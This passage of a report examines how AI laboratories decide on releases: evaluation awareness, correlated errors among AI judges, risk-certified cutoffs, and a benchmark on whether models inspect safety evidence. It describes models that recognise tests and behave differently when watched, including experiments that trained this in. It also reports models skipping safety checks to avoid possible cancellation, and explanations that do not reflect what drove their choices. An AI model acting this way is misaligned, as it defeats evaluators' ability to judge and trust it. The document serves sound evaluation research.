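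The size of the effect can change from one version to the next. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes work by the interpretability company Goodfire and AISI on two versions of an open model that differed only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Statements that the model was in a test appeared roughly twice as often in the later version's output, and these statements were associated with inflated safety scores. A false-pass rate that was accurate for one version may therefore be too low for the next, even if the test has not changed.

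*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable. The model said it was being tested in too many runs for evaluators to discard them.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues found that six open models internally represented the difference between tests and real use, yet at least 94% of their answers to test questions gave no sign of it. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style when they seemed to be under test. When they removed every detectable mention of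 testing from one model's reasoning, a 7% difference in style remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65%. The experiment shows that unstated recognition of a test can drive behaviour, but not how often it does, because these models were trained to behave this way.

### Outcomes that never arrive

A laboratory sees outcomes mainly for the versions it releases, which makes it hard to correct its error rates from experience.

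An overconfident laboratory discovers its error through harmful releases that it cannot undo. In the rerun of the three-test example, 23% of released systems are unready, when the laboratory expects fewer than 4%. It will notice eventually, but after five releases there is still a 27% chance that it has seen no failure. If half of the unready systems do harm that nobody traces back to them, that chance rises to 54%. An underconfident laboratory has almost no way to discover its error, because it releases nothing and so never sees a system that would have been safe.

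Even a clear series of bad releases does not show which assumption was wrong. If 23% of released systems turn out to be unready, the false-pass rate could be 60%, or it could be 30%, as assumed, with only 11% of systems ready in the first place. The difference matters because a fourth straight pass would raise the belief that a system is ready to 91% in the second case, which is enough to justify release, but only to 84% in the first, which is not. The share of systems that pass all three tests would help to distinguish the two cases, since it would be 47% in the first and about 10% in the second. But a laboratory with only a handful of systems cannot estimate that share well.

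A laboratory can work around the missing outcomes by building systems it knows are unready, as Montoya and colleagues did on a small scale, and counting how many pass. If 6 of 20 pass, the estimated false-pass rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. The three-test plan loses money if the false-pass rate is above 43%, so 20 systems are too few to show that the plan is worthwhile. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, in which case even a large sample would underestimate the false-pass rate.

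### Cutoffs certified on past outcomes

If a laboratory does have enough past outcomes, it can choose a cutoff without trusting the scores as probabilities. Learn then Test, a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and others, does this for a stated limit on risk, such as "at most 15% of what we let through may be harmful". It works as follows:

1. Fix a list of cutoffs and the order in which to test them, before looking at the outcomes.
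2. For the first cutoff, count how many past cases it would have let through and how many of those were harmful.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing so few harmful cases if the true share were at the limit.
4. If that probability is at most 10%, accept the cutoff and go on to the next. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the accepted cutoff that lets the most through. If there is none, let nothing through.

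If future cases resemble past ones, the chance of choosing a cutoff that breaks the limit is at most 10%, however badly calibrated the scores are.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compares this method with two simpler rules. The "naive" rule treats the model's score as a probability and sets the cutoff equal to the limit. The "empirical" rule picks the most permissive cutoff that stayed within the limit on past data. The comparison covers 282 combinations of model, dataset and limit. The models return a score instead of text, and they were tested on tasks such as blocking harmful prompts, spotting unsafe behaviour by agents and discarding irrelevant documents.

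| Rule | Combinations with a measurable risk | Share that exceeded the limit | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The naive rule was too loose in some cases and too strict in others. With a limit of 15% on the harmful share, 61% of the prompts that one model let through were harmful. On another dataset, a different model kept the harmful share to 3% but blocked almost a third of the harmless prompts. Learn then Test chose a looser cutoff for that second model, which let through 97% of the harmless prompts and kept the harmful share within the limit, at 13%. The empirical rule exceeded the limit more often than the naive one but by much less, since it picks cutoffs that only just met the limit on past data and leaves no margin for chance variation.

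Good average calibration does not guarantee a useful cutoff, because it is measured over all cases, while the risk depends on errors among the cases the cutoff lets through. When Messoudi and Mansar retrained a model, its scores on one set of documents became worse calibrated but better at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

Learn then Test achieved its low failure rate partly by often selecting no cutoff. It found no acceptable cutoff in 129 of the 282 combinations, and with a limit of 5% it found one in only 10 of 47. Retraining one of the models on about 10,000 labelled examples raised its number of certified combinations from 13 to 31 out of 36, so a better signal can help more than a better-chosen cutoff. But a laboratory that sees few outcomes lacks the labelled examples needed for such retraining.

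The shortage is severe for whole releases. Even if no past case was harmful, certifying a limit α with an error probability δ takes at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

past cases that the cutoff would have let through. In the three-test example, releasing breaks even when 10% of released systems are unready. To certify that limit with δ = 10%, a laboratory would need 22 comparable past releases, all of them known to be ready. A limit of 5% would take 45 and a limit of 1% would take 230. Ten faultless releases certify only that the unready share is below about 21%.

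The past releases would also have to be random draws from the same source as the next one. Successive AI models are not, especially if newer ones are better at recognising when they are being tested. The method is therefore much better suited to decisions a developer makes thousands of times, such as whether to block a prompt, than to the decision to release a model.

### Guarding against a range of beliefs

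When data are too scarce to determine the probabilities, a laboratory can consider a range of them and choose the policy with the best worst case. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) applies this idea to deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The decision-maker in the model starts with a range of beliefs, updates each one as evidence arrives, and loses some payoff for every moment spent observing. The model also requires consistency over time, so that a plan that is best at the start stays best as the results come in.

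Such caution can mean more testing, because the decision-maker should accept a hypothesis only when even the least favourable belief in the range is high enough. But Epstein and Ji find that it can also mean stopping sooner. Suppose each expert on a panel has a single starting belief from the range. The cautious decision-maker should stop if all the experts would stop and take the same action, but it may also be best to stop even when all of them would continue.

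Each expert is sure of one belief, and so is confident about how informative the next observations will be. The cautious decision-maker is unsure, and plans for the case in which those observations are least likely to resolve the question. More evidence so looks less valuable to the decision-maker, but costs the same. Checking a plan against many separate beliefs, as analysts often do, can therefore exaggerate the value of more testing. Epstein and Ji prove this result for the case where two kinds of error are equally serious, and conjecture that it holds more widely.

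They also work through a bet on the colour of a ball. One urn is half red and half blue. The other has either 62.5% or 37.5% red balls, and the decision-maker can pay to watch a noisy signal of which it is. If the chance that red is the majority lies between 48% and 52%, it is best to watch briefly and then bet on the unknown urn. If the range is 47.5% to 52.5%, it is best to bet on the known urn without watching. The switch comes when the range is 4.88 percentage points wide. Up to that point, a wider range means slightly longer observation. Their formulas put the average time at about 0.606 units with no ambiguity and 0.609 with the narrower range, so in this example the main effect of widening the range is that observation abruptly stops being worthwhile.

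The release problem is simpler because abandoning a system is worth zero whether or not it was ready. The worst case is therefore always the lowest belief in the range, and the cautious laboratory acts exactly like an ordinary one that holds that belief. If its starting belief is between 40% and 60%, it should run the three tests, which are worth 0.107 at 40%. If the range extends down to 25%, it should abandon the system untested, because with three tests available, testing is worthwhile only above 28.6%.

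None of this would have helped the laboratory in the rerun, because its starting belief was correct and its mistake was about the test. Epstein and Ji assume that the decision-maker knows how the signal behaves. The range therefore has to cover the false-pass rate as well as the starting belief. Suppose the laboratory has five tests and plans for a false-pass rate of 54%, the top of the interval from its 20 flawed systems. The best plan is then to release only after five straight passes. The next table compares this plan with the one based on the 30% estimate, with payoffs shown after test costs.

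| True false-pass rate | Four passes, one failure allowed unless it comes first | Five straight passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.256 | 0.229 |
| 54% | −0.55 | 0.027 |
| 60% | −0.93 | −0.12 |

The cautious plan gives up about a tenth of the payoff if the test is as good as estimated, but it avoids most of the loss if the test is much worse, even at 60%, which is outside the range the plan was designed for.

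If the range had extended to 60%, no plan with five tests would have had a positive worst-case payoff, so the laboratory should have abandoned the system without testing it. With seven tests, it should have gone ahead with testing, because requiring seven straight passes would still have given a worst-case payoff of about 0.04.

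## What goes wrong when signals are not independent

A laboratory can know every test's error rates exactly and still trust several passes too much. The examples so far multiply the likelihood ratios of successive results, which is correct only if the tests' errors are independent given the system's true readiness. But tests often share a source of error, such as overlapping questions, the same AI grader or a model that recognises all of them as tests.

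### Three tests that may be one

In the three-test example, the laboratory releases its system only after three straight passes. The starting belief (50%) and the payoffs (+1 and −9) are as before, and this time the assumed pass rates of 90% and 30% are right. But suppose that, with probability q, all three tests repeat one result.

If the tests are independent, the plan has an expected payoff of 0.243 before test costs. If they repeat one result, a single lucky pass leads to a release, and the expected payoff is

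0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 9 = −0.90

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

0.243(1 − q) − 0.90q = 0.243 − 1.143q

The gain is gone when q is about 0.21, or about 0.18 once test costs are included.

| Probability q that the tests repeat one result | Unready systems that pass all three | Correct belief after three passes | Expected payoff before test costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 96.4% | 0.243 |
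| 0.10 | 5.4% | 93.2% | 0.129 |
| 0.21 | 8.4% | 90.1% | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 16.4% | 83.3% | −0.33 |
| 1 | 30% | 75% | −0.90 |

You could not detect the problem from any single test's record, because the rows differ only in the tests' joint results. In every row, 90% of ready systems and 30% of unready ones pass each test, so one pass still means a 75% chance of readiness.

Adding more tests with the same weakness may not help. If q is 0.3, the correct belief peaks at 88.4% after four straight passes, so no unbroken run of passes can justify a release. After 20 passes, the belief falls to 80%. Even a ready system fails one independent test in ten, so a run that long probably means the tests are repeating one result.

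A failure can therefore be reassuring. Four passes and one failure show that the tests are not copies of one another, and they raise the belief to 92%, while five passes raise it only to 88%. (Real tests are rarely either perfect copies or fully independent, so the effect would usually be weaker.)

### The effective number of signals

A common way to summarise shared error is the effective number of signals, which is the number of independent signals whose average would be equally precise. Suppose n signals have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

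σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

For independent signals it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the three-test example, ρ equals q. At the break-even value of 0.21, the three tests count as about 2.1 independent tests. This fits the earlier result that two independent passes raise the belief to exactly 90%. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, a thousand signals count as no more than 2.5 independent ones.

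The formula assumes that all signals are equally noisy and all pairs equally correlated. It also measures the precision of an average. A rule that requires every test to pass depends instead on how often an unready system passes all of them, which pairwise correlations do not determine.

Suppose 30% of unready systems pass each test and 9% pass any given pair, as independence implies, but every unready system that passes two tests also passes the third. The pairwise correlations are all zero, and the effective number is three. Yet 9% of unready systems pass all three tests, instead of the 2.7% expected under independence. If ready systems behave as before, the plan loses 0.04 instead of gaining 0.243.

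*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this kind of joint failure. On a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed on 5.2% of the questions, about 2.5 times as often as a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted. On 130 graduate-level science questions, there was no question that all 52 models failed. Joint failure therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

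### Nine judges, about two votes

Laboratories often use AI models to grade other models' answers, and may use several in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the judges decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

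The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

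Some of these shared errors could come from items that are hard for everyone or whose majority view is debatable, but the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the study's three sets of sentences.

The obvious remedies did little. Judges from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs spanned two companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved the vote. On two of the three sets of sentences, the best single judge clearly beat the panel, but a laboratory could identify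 that judge only if it already knew many of the correct answers.

Each of Kohli's tasks had a short list of possible answers, and none was a safety evaluation. Still, if q in the three-test example were as high as 0.391, the plan would lose 0.20 instead of gaining 0.243.

### Which models share errors

Better models are not necessarily more independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using more than 350 models. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

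Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, used the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they differed in all of these ways. On the first leaderboard, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the second leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more, adding about seven and eight points respectively.

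These percentages cannot be used in the formula for the effective number because they describe which wrong answer two models give, not how often both are wrong, and a pass-or-fail test has only one way to be wrong. But the percentages suggest that a laboratory that picks the most accurate models as judges may also be picking the ones with the most similar errors.

Shared errors also distort grades, because a judge that would make the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. A laboratory that uses its previous model to grade the next one could therefore miss the flaws the two models share.

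### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three judges give a system safety scores of 8, 8 and 7. Its true score might be about 8, with each judge nearly right, or 4, with all three fooled by the same polished answers. No calculation from the scores alone can distinguish these cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this in general by showing that lowering a system's true quality and raising every judge's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged.

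Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between judges. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, all unrelated to one another. With J judges,

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance/J

expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's average.

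| Panel of four judges | Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| Varied judges | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The varied judges disagree four times as much, but their average is far more accurate, so a laboratory that chose its judges for consistency would end up with the less accurate panel.

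Error that the judges share becomes more dangerous when a developer picks the best-scoring of many candidates, because a candidate can win because of a flaw common to all the judges. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if the errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, the winner's score is too high by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias. K is the number of candidates and v is the variance of the panel's average error. With 32 candidates, an error variance of 1 for each judge and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of judges, the limit is 2.6 for one judge and 2.1 for four, and it approaches 1.9 as the panel grows.

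Panels still have some value. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, judges chose among a small model's answers to school mathematics problems. A panel of five picked a correct answer about three percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and it overrated the winning answers less. No method of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average at picking correct answers.

### What outside checks can add

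To detect a shared error, a laboratory has to compare the panel with something outside it, such as an answer key or a human audit. A single check is not enough if it also has errors. Suppose the panel's average error has variance 0.625 and the check's error has variance 1. The difference between the two errors has variance 1.625, and the laboratory cannot tell how much of that variance comes from the panel.

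Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The laboratory measures the gap between the panel and each check, then calculates the covariance of the two gaps. The checks' errors cancel on average, leaving the panel's error variance of 0.625. In simulations with independent checks, the method came within 0.002 of that value.

This approach is much harder to use on real systems because the two checks have to be independent, and the judges are not. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate AI judge. When they compared two AI checks from different model families, the rankings were moderately similar on mathematics, but on open-ended questions one check tended to rank higher what the other ranked lower. Safety judgments are usually more like open-ended questions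 than mathematics.

The method also needs a lot of data. On the mathematics problems, which had an answer key, Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to try to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's error. The allowance for sampling error was 0.61, while the estimated variance was only 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

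A laboratory that only wants to know whether its three-test plan is safe can directly measure the joint failure rate, which is the share of unready systems that pass all three tests, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* recommends. If ready systems pass all three tests 73% of the time, the plan breaks even, ignoring test costs, when 8.1% of unready systems also pass all three. The laboratory could build 36 systems that it knows are unready and run all three tests on each. If none passed all three, it could be 95% confident that the joint failure rate was below 8.1%. But even if the tests were fully independent, at least one of the 36 would pass all three about 63% of the time, and the laboratory would then need a larger sample.

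### Relying on the best source alone

A laboratory may know how good each test is but have no way to find out how the tests' errors are related. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) looks for the policy with the best worst case over every possible pattern of correlation. With two possible states and two actions, such as ready or unready and release or withhold, that policy is to use the single best source and ignore the others.

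Their example is a treatment for Covid. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treating a Covid patient gains 30 and treating a flu patient loses 20. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases. A fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases, so not having a fever points towards Covid. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together.

- **Treat only patients with a cough:** 0.5 × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5
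- **Treat only patients without a fever:** 0.5 × (0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5

The amount each rule earns does not depend on the correlation between the two symptoms. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no rule combining the symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5.

If the symptoms were in fact independent for patients with the same disease, the best rule would be to treat everyone except those who have a fever and no cough. It would earn 8.75, so ignoring the fever would earn only 0.25 less.

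The loss can be much larger. In the three-test example, a single test is worth nothing, so the cautious laboratory abandons the system untested. If the tests are independent, it gives up the entire 0.243.

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning lets several weak signals combine into a strong one, but the cautious laboratory never acts more boldly than its most favourable single source would justify. A less cautious laboratory could use its average estimate of q, since the plan's payoff falls linearly as q rises. If it gave q a 20% chance of being 0.5 and an 80% chance of being zero, the average would be 0.1, and the three tests would be worth 0.129 before costs.

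Partial knowledge also helps, because a laboratory that knows how the errors within a group of tests are related can treat the group as one source. Three tests that it has shown to be independent would form a source worth 0.243, even if it knew nothing about how they relate to a fourth. Knowing only that the sources have a common origin, such as shared training data, does not help, because de Oliveira and colleagues show that a common origin could produce any pattern of correlation.

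More options can justify using more sources. Suppose doctors also have a flu treatment with the opposite payoffs. Basing the Covid treatment on the cough and the flu treatment on the fever guarantees a total payoff of 17, while basing both on one symptom guarantees 15. In general, with two states and n actions, a cautious decision-maker never needs more than n − 1 sources. A laboratory choosing whether to withhold, pilot or fully release a system would need at most two tests, one that separates "withhold" from "pilot" well and another that separates "pilot" from "release" well. With three or more states, even a choice between two actions can require several sources.

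### When today's score predicts tomorrow's

Errors can also be related over time. The thresholds for rationing releases depended only on how many periods and releases were left, because one version's score did not help predict the next. If scores are related, the state must also include whatever helps predict later scores, such as the latest score or a belief about how well the whole programme is going.

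Suppose a developer can release only one of two versions. The first is worth 3 or 5 with equal probability, and the second is worth 0 or 8 with equal probability. The developer learns each version's value when it arrives. If the two values are independent, waiting for the second version is worth 4 on average, so the developer should release the first version if it is worth 5 and wait if it is worth 3.

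Let d be the probability that the second version has the same quality as the first, whether good or bad. Waiting is worth 8d after a first version worth 5, and 8(1 − d) after one worth 3.

| d | Waiting after a 5 | Waiting after a 3 | Best policy | Its value | Value if the developer assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | Release a 5, wait after a 3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Release a 5, wait after a 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
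| 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | Release a 5, wait after a 3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 | Wait after a 5, release a 3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

In the last row, a high score is a reason to wait because it predicts an even better next version, and a low score is a reason to release because the next version will probably be worse. A developer who used the ordinary threshold of 4 would do the opposite and earn less than one who always released the first version.

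The policy reverses when d is above 0.625. Above that threshold, each extra unit of value in the first version predicts more than one extra unit in the second. *Mislearning from censored data* (He, 2022) proves that the same condition reverses the best policy in a model with normally distributed values.

The condition is hard to meet when successive versions vary equally in value, because the second version's expected value then cannot rise faster than the first version's value. In the example, the second version varies four times as much, so a correlation of only 0.25 is enough. A high score is therefore most likely to justify waiting when early success makes much larger gains possible.

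### Learning from sequences cut short

A developer who misjudges how signals are related over time may not be able to correct the mistake from experience, because releasing a version ends the search and hides what would have come next. Kevin He studies people who wrongly expect reversals, such as good luck after bad. His model has two periods and one choice, like that of a manager who either hires the first candidate or waits for a second.

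Suppose many teams each have two versions and can release only one. The versions' scores are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the best cutoff for releasing the first version is 50. But the teams believe that for every point the first version scores below average, the second will tend to score half a point above average.

Teams that release every first version scoring above 50 see a second version only when the first scored below 50. Those rejected versions average 42, so the teams expect a rebound, with second versions scoring about 4 points above their usual average. Second versions actually average 50, as always. The teams attribute 4 of those points to the rebound and wrongly conclude that the usual average for second versions is only 46.

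This mistake requires both the false belief and the missing data. If the teams also saw what followed the good first versions, their errors would cancel out, because they would expect those second versions to be worse than they are. Teams with a correct view of dependence would learn the right average even from the incomplete data.

*Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018), an earlier draft of the same study, shows how the mistake grows as each generation learns from those before it. Pessimism about later versions lowers the cutoff, so people search again only after even worse first results. They then expect a larger rebound, and when it doesn't come, they become more pessimistic.

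If each group of teams in the example learns from the group before, the first lowers its cutoff from 50 to 47.3 and the next to 46.8. The cutoff settles at 46.6, with the teams believing that second versions average 44.9. The loss is small here because the released version averages 53.8 instead of 54.0. The teams' belief is off by much more than that, and it would do more damage if they also used it to decide whether to continue the programme.

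A developer can make the same kind of mistake without being superstitious about luck. Suppose scores are positively related, so that every point by which the first version falls short predicts half a point less for the second, but the teams assume independence. They see only second versions that follow poor first versions. These average 46, and the teams take this as the average for all second versions. By He's formula, their cutoff eventually settles at about 43.9, although the best cutoff is still 50. People who expect too much continuation instead become too optimistic and wait too long.

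He finds that making it cheaper to continue the search reduces the pessimism, because people stop less often and see more of what comes next. A laboratory could go further by building and scoring later versions even after it has used its release. In the example with independent scores, the teams would then learn that second versions average 50 and return to the correct cutoff, even if they still believed in rebounds.

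## How people, AI models and laboratories make these decisions

People who ration scarce or irreversible choices rarely solve a recursion first, but we can still compare what they do with what the theory recommends, as far as the records allow.

### Caseworkers in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues looked for signs of rationing in the records of the St. Louis homelessness service from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed each household either in an emergency shelter, the usual option, or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and more stable. They relied on professional judgment in those years, so there was no official rule to override. Pokharel and colleagues derived one from the records by training a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict placements from 34 facts about each household. They counted an override whenever the actual placement differed from the tree's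 prediction.

Caseworkers overrode the tree in both directions. In an upgrade, they gave transitional housing to a household that the tree would have sent to a shelter. In rationing, they did the reverse, which saved a scarce place in transitional housing.

Caseworkers rationed less often when more households had left transitional housing in the previous week. Each extra departure was associated with 4.8% lower odds of rationing. If caseworkers had been rationing 20% of the households they could, the rate would be about 19% with one more departure and about 17% with 4.4 more, which is a typical variation. Departures from shelters were associated with more rationing and fewer upgrades. The overall rate of overrides hardly changed in either case, so free places seem to have affected the direction of overrides more than their number.

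The theory predicts this pattern because the threshold for using a scarce place falls when more places are available. Any theory in which caseworkers respond to scarcity also predicts it, so Pokharel and colleagues treat the result only as a consistency check. To show that caseworkers budget places, they would have to know whether caseworkers passed over moderate gains to save places for larger ones, and the records do not include the gains.

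The odds of an override also varied with the calendar. They were 1.244 times as high on Mondays as from Tuesday to Friday, and 0.592 times as high in December as in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. Pokharel and colleagues expect overrides to be used early like this when the gains from overriding have a thin tail, but they point out that staffing and intake could produce the same pattern. A household that waits out the weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, so caseworkers may disagree with the usual placement more often. A higher number of placements on Mondays could not by itself raise the override rate, because the rate is a share of that day's placements. The data cannot separate these explanations, and Pokharel and colleagues present the calendar results as description.

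The budgeting explanation looks even weaker when upgrades and rationing are separated. In the model, the scarce action is an upgrade, but upgrades show no clear Monday peak (odds ratio 1.14, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.42) and were not clearly rarer in November or December than in October. The calendar pattern comes mostly from rationing, which saves scarce places instead of using them.

### Whether AI models look before they act

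Laboratories may soon let AI agents make some decisions about testing. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models a choice between inspecting a safety report and deploying a system at once. Each model played a professional role, such as a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage assistant. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. A model that inspected the report saw a finding, then chose whether to halt, proceed or deploy after a partial fix.

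Tafveez varied the stated probability that the report contained a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), the severity of the likely problem and the cost of inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points). In a fifth cost condition, asking for the report would trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project. Combining these conditions with five professional settings and three ways of presenting the evidence produced 900 scenarios. Each model responded to each scenario five times. The table shows how often the models inspected when the prompt offered the report directly.

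| Model | Overall | Negligible problem | Severe problem | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity had a much larger effect than probability, which moved no model by more than 21 percentage points. Cost also had a large effect. In a follow-up on 50 selected scenarios, all four models inspected every time when inspection was free and carried no obligations. A cost of 60 points reduced the inspection rate to 18% for o3, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, and 72% for Opus.

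People sometimes avoid information because knowing would oblige them to act, and Tafveez tested whether models do the same. When inspection was free but o3 would have to fix any problem it found, at the risk of delaying or cancelling the project, it inspected only 40% of the time. When the prompt kept the duty to fix problems but left out that risk, it inspected 86% of the time. The risk therefore seems to have deterred o3 more than the duty did.

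### When inspecting would pay

Tafveez does not set a correct answer for the choice to inspect, but a simple calculation can supply one. Assume that every problem causes a failure and that inspecting always reveals it. With a probability p of a problem and an inspection cost c, the expected payoffs are

deploy without inspecting: 100(1 − p) − 150p

inspect, and halt if there is a problem: 100(1 − p) − c

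Inspecting is better when its cost, c, is less than 150p, where p is the chance of a problem. The break-even cost is therefore 15 points when p is 10%, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%. Across the four fixed costs, a model that followed this rule would inspect half the time when p is 10% and every time when p is 70%. This rise of 50 percentage points is more than twice the largest that Tafveez observed.

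Much of the models' apparent neglect of probability could be an artifact of assuming that every problem causes a failure. The prompts do not specify how often problems cause failures, and a negligible problem in this benchmark is a documentation error with no functional impact, which presumably never causes one. If a problem causes a failure less than 40% of the time, deploying with it still has a positive expected payoff, so inspecting is worth nothing however likely the problem is. If only the two higher levels of severity lead to failures, the rule predicts an average rise of 25 points, not far from the 13 to 21 points observed in the three models that weren't already near 100%. It also predicts the large effect of severity that was observed.

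The models depart more clearly from the rule when the problem is severe. Sonnet inspected in 98% of those scenarios, so it must have inspected in at least 94% of the ones with a 10% chance of a problem, where the rule recommends spending no more than 15 points. Its extra caution may be reasonable, because the severe problem is systematic bias against a protected group and the points may not capture all of that harm. Opus's 85% inspection rate for negligible problems is harder to justify, since finding one should not change the decision.

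The benchmark also differs from a real release because a model that skips the inspection has to deploy, while a developer could abandon the system. With that option, the break-even cost of an inspection would rise from 15 points at a 10% chance of a problem to 60 at 40%, then fall to 30 at 70%, because a developer who thinks a system is probably faulty can avoid the loss without inspecting it.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. Almost all of the explanations described weighing costs against benefits. When Tafveez raised the probability of a problem to 70% in scenarios that Sonnet had skipped, Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in at least 92% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Presenting vague background records as a report changed 48% to 80% of the selected decisions, depending on the model, but the models mentioned the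 change in presentation in only 20% to 68% of explanations. Tafveez picked these cases because they were likely to be sensitive, so the percentages show what can sway a model but not how often it happens.

Once the models had seen a serious problem, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases. The larger risk for a laboratory that uses such agents may be that they never inspect. The laboratory could reduce that risk by making inspection compulsory or free. However, the experiment is artificial because the prompt spells out the option to inspect, while an agent at work would first have to notice that it lacked evidence. The models may also recognise that they are in a test.

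### Anthropic's release decisions in 2026

When AI companies release a new model, they often publish a system card that reports the model's tests and explains the release decision. Anthropic's cards from 2026 cover several decisions, though other companies may decide differently.

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and announced that it would give access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs of strong abilities led the company, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. After staff began using the model on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, testing showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

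Anthropic said its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, it judged that catastrophic risk remained low. One of the policy's thresholds was whether AI had compressed two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

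Anthropic also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. The theory explains how a company could be right to hold back its best-aligned model. With the earlier payoffs of +1 and −9, the developer needs to be 90% confident that the model is ready. If greater capability raises the loss from 9 to 99, the developer needs to be 99% confident. A model can therefore be more likely to be ready than its predecessor and still fall further short of the threshold.

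Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. The safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and they also catch some harmless requests. Anthropic set them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Such safeguards lower the expected harm from a release but don't strengthen the evidence about the underlying model. The decision then depends on how well the safeguards work, which has to be tested separately.

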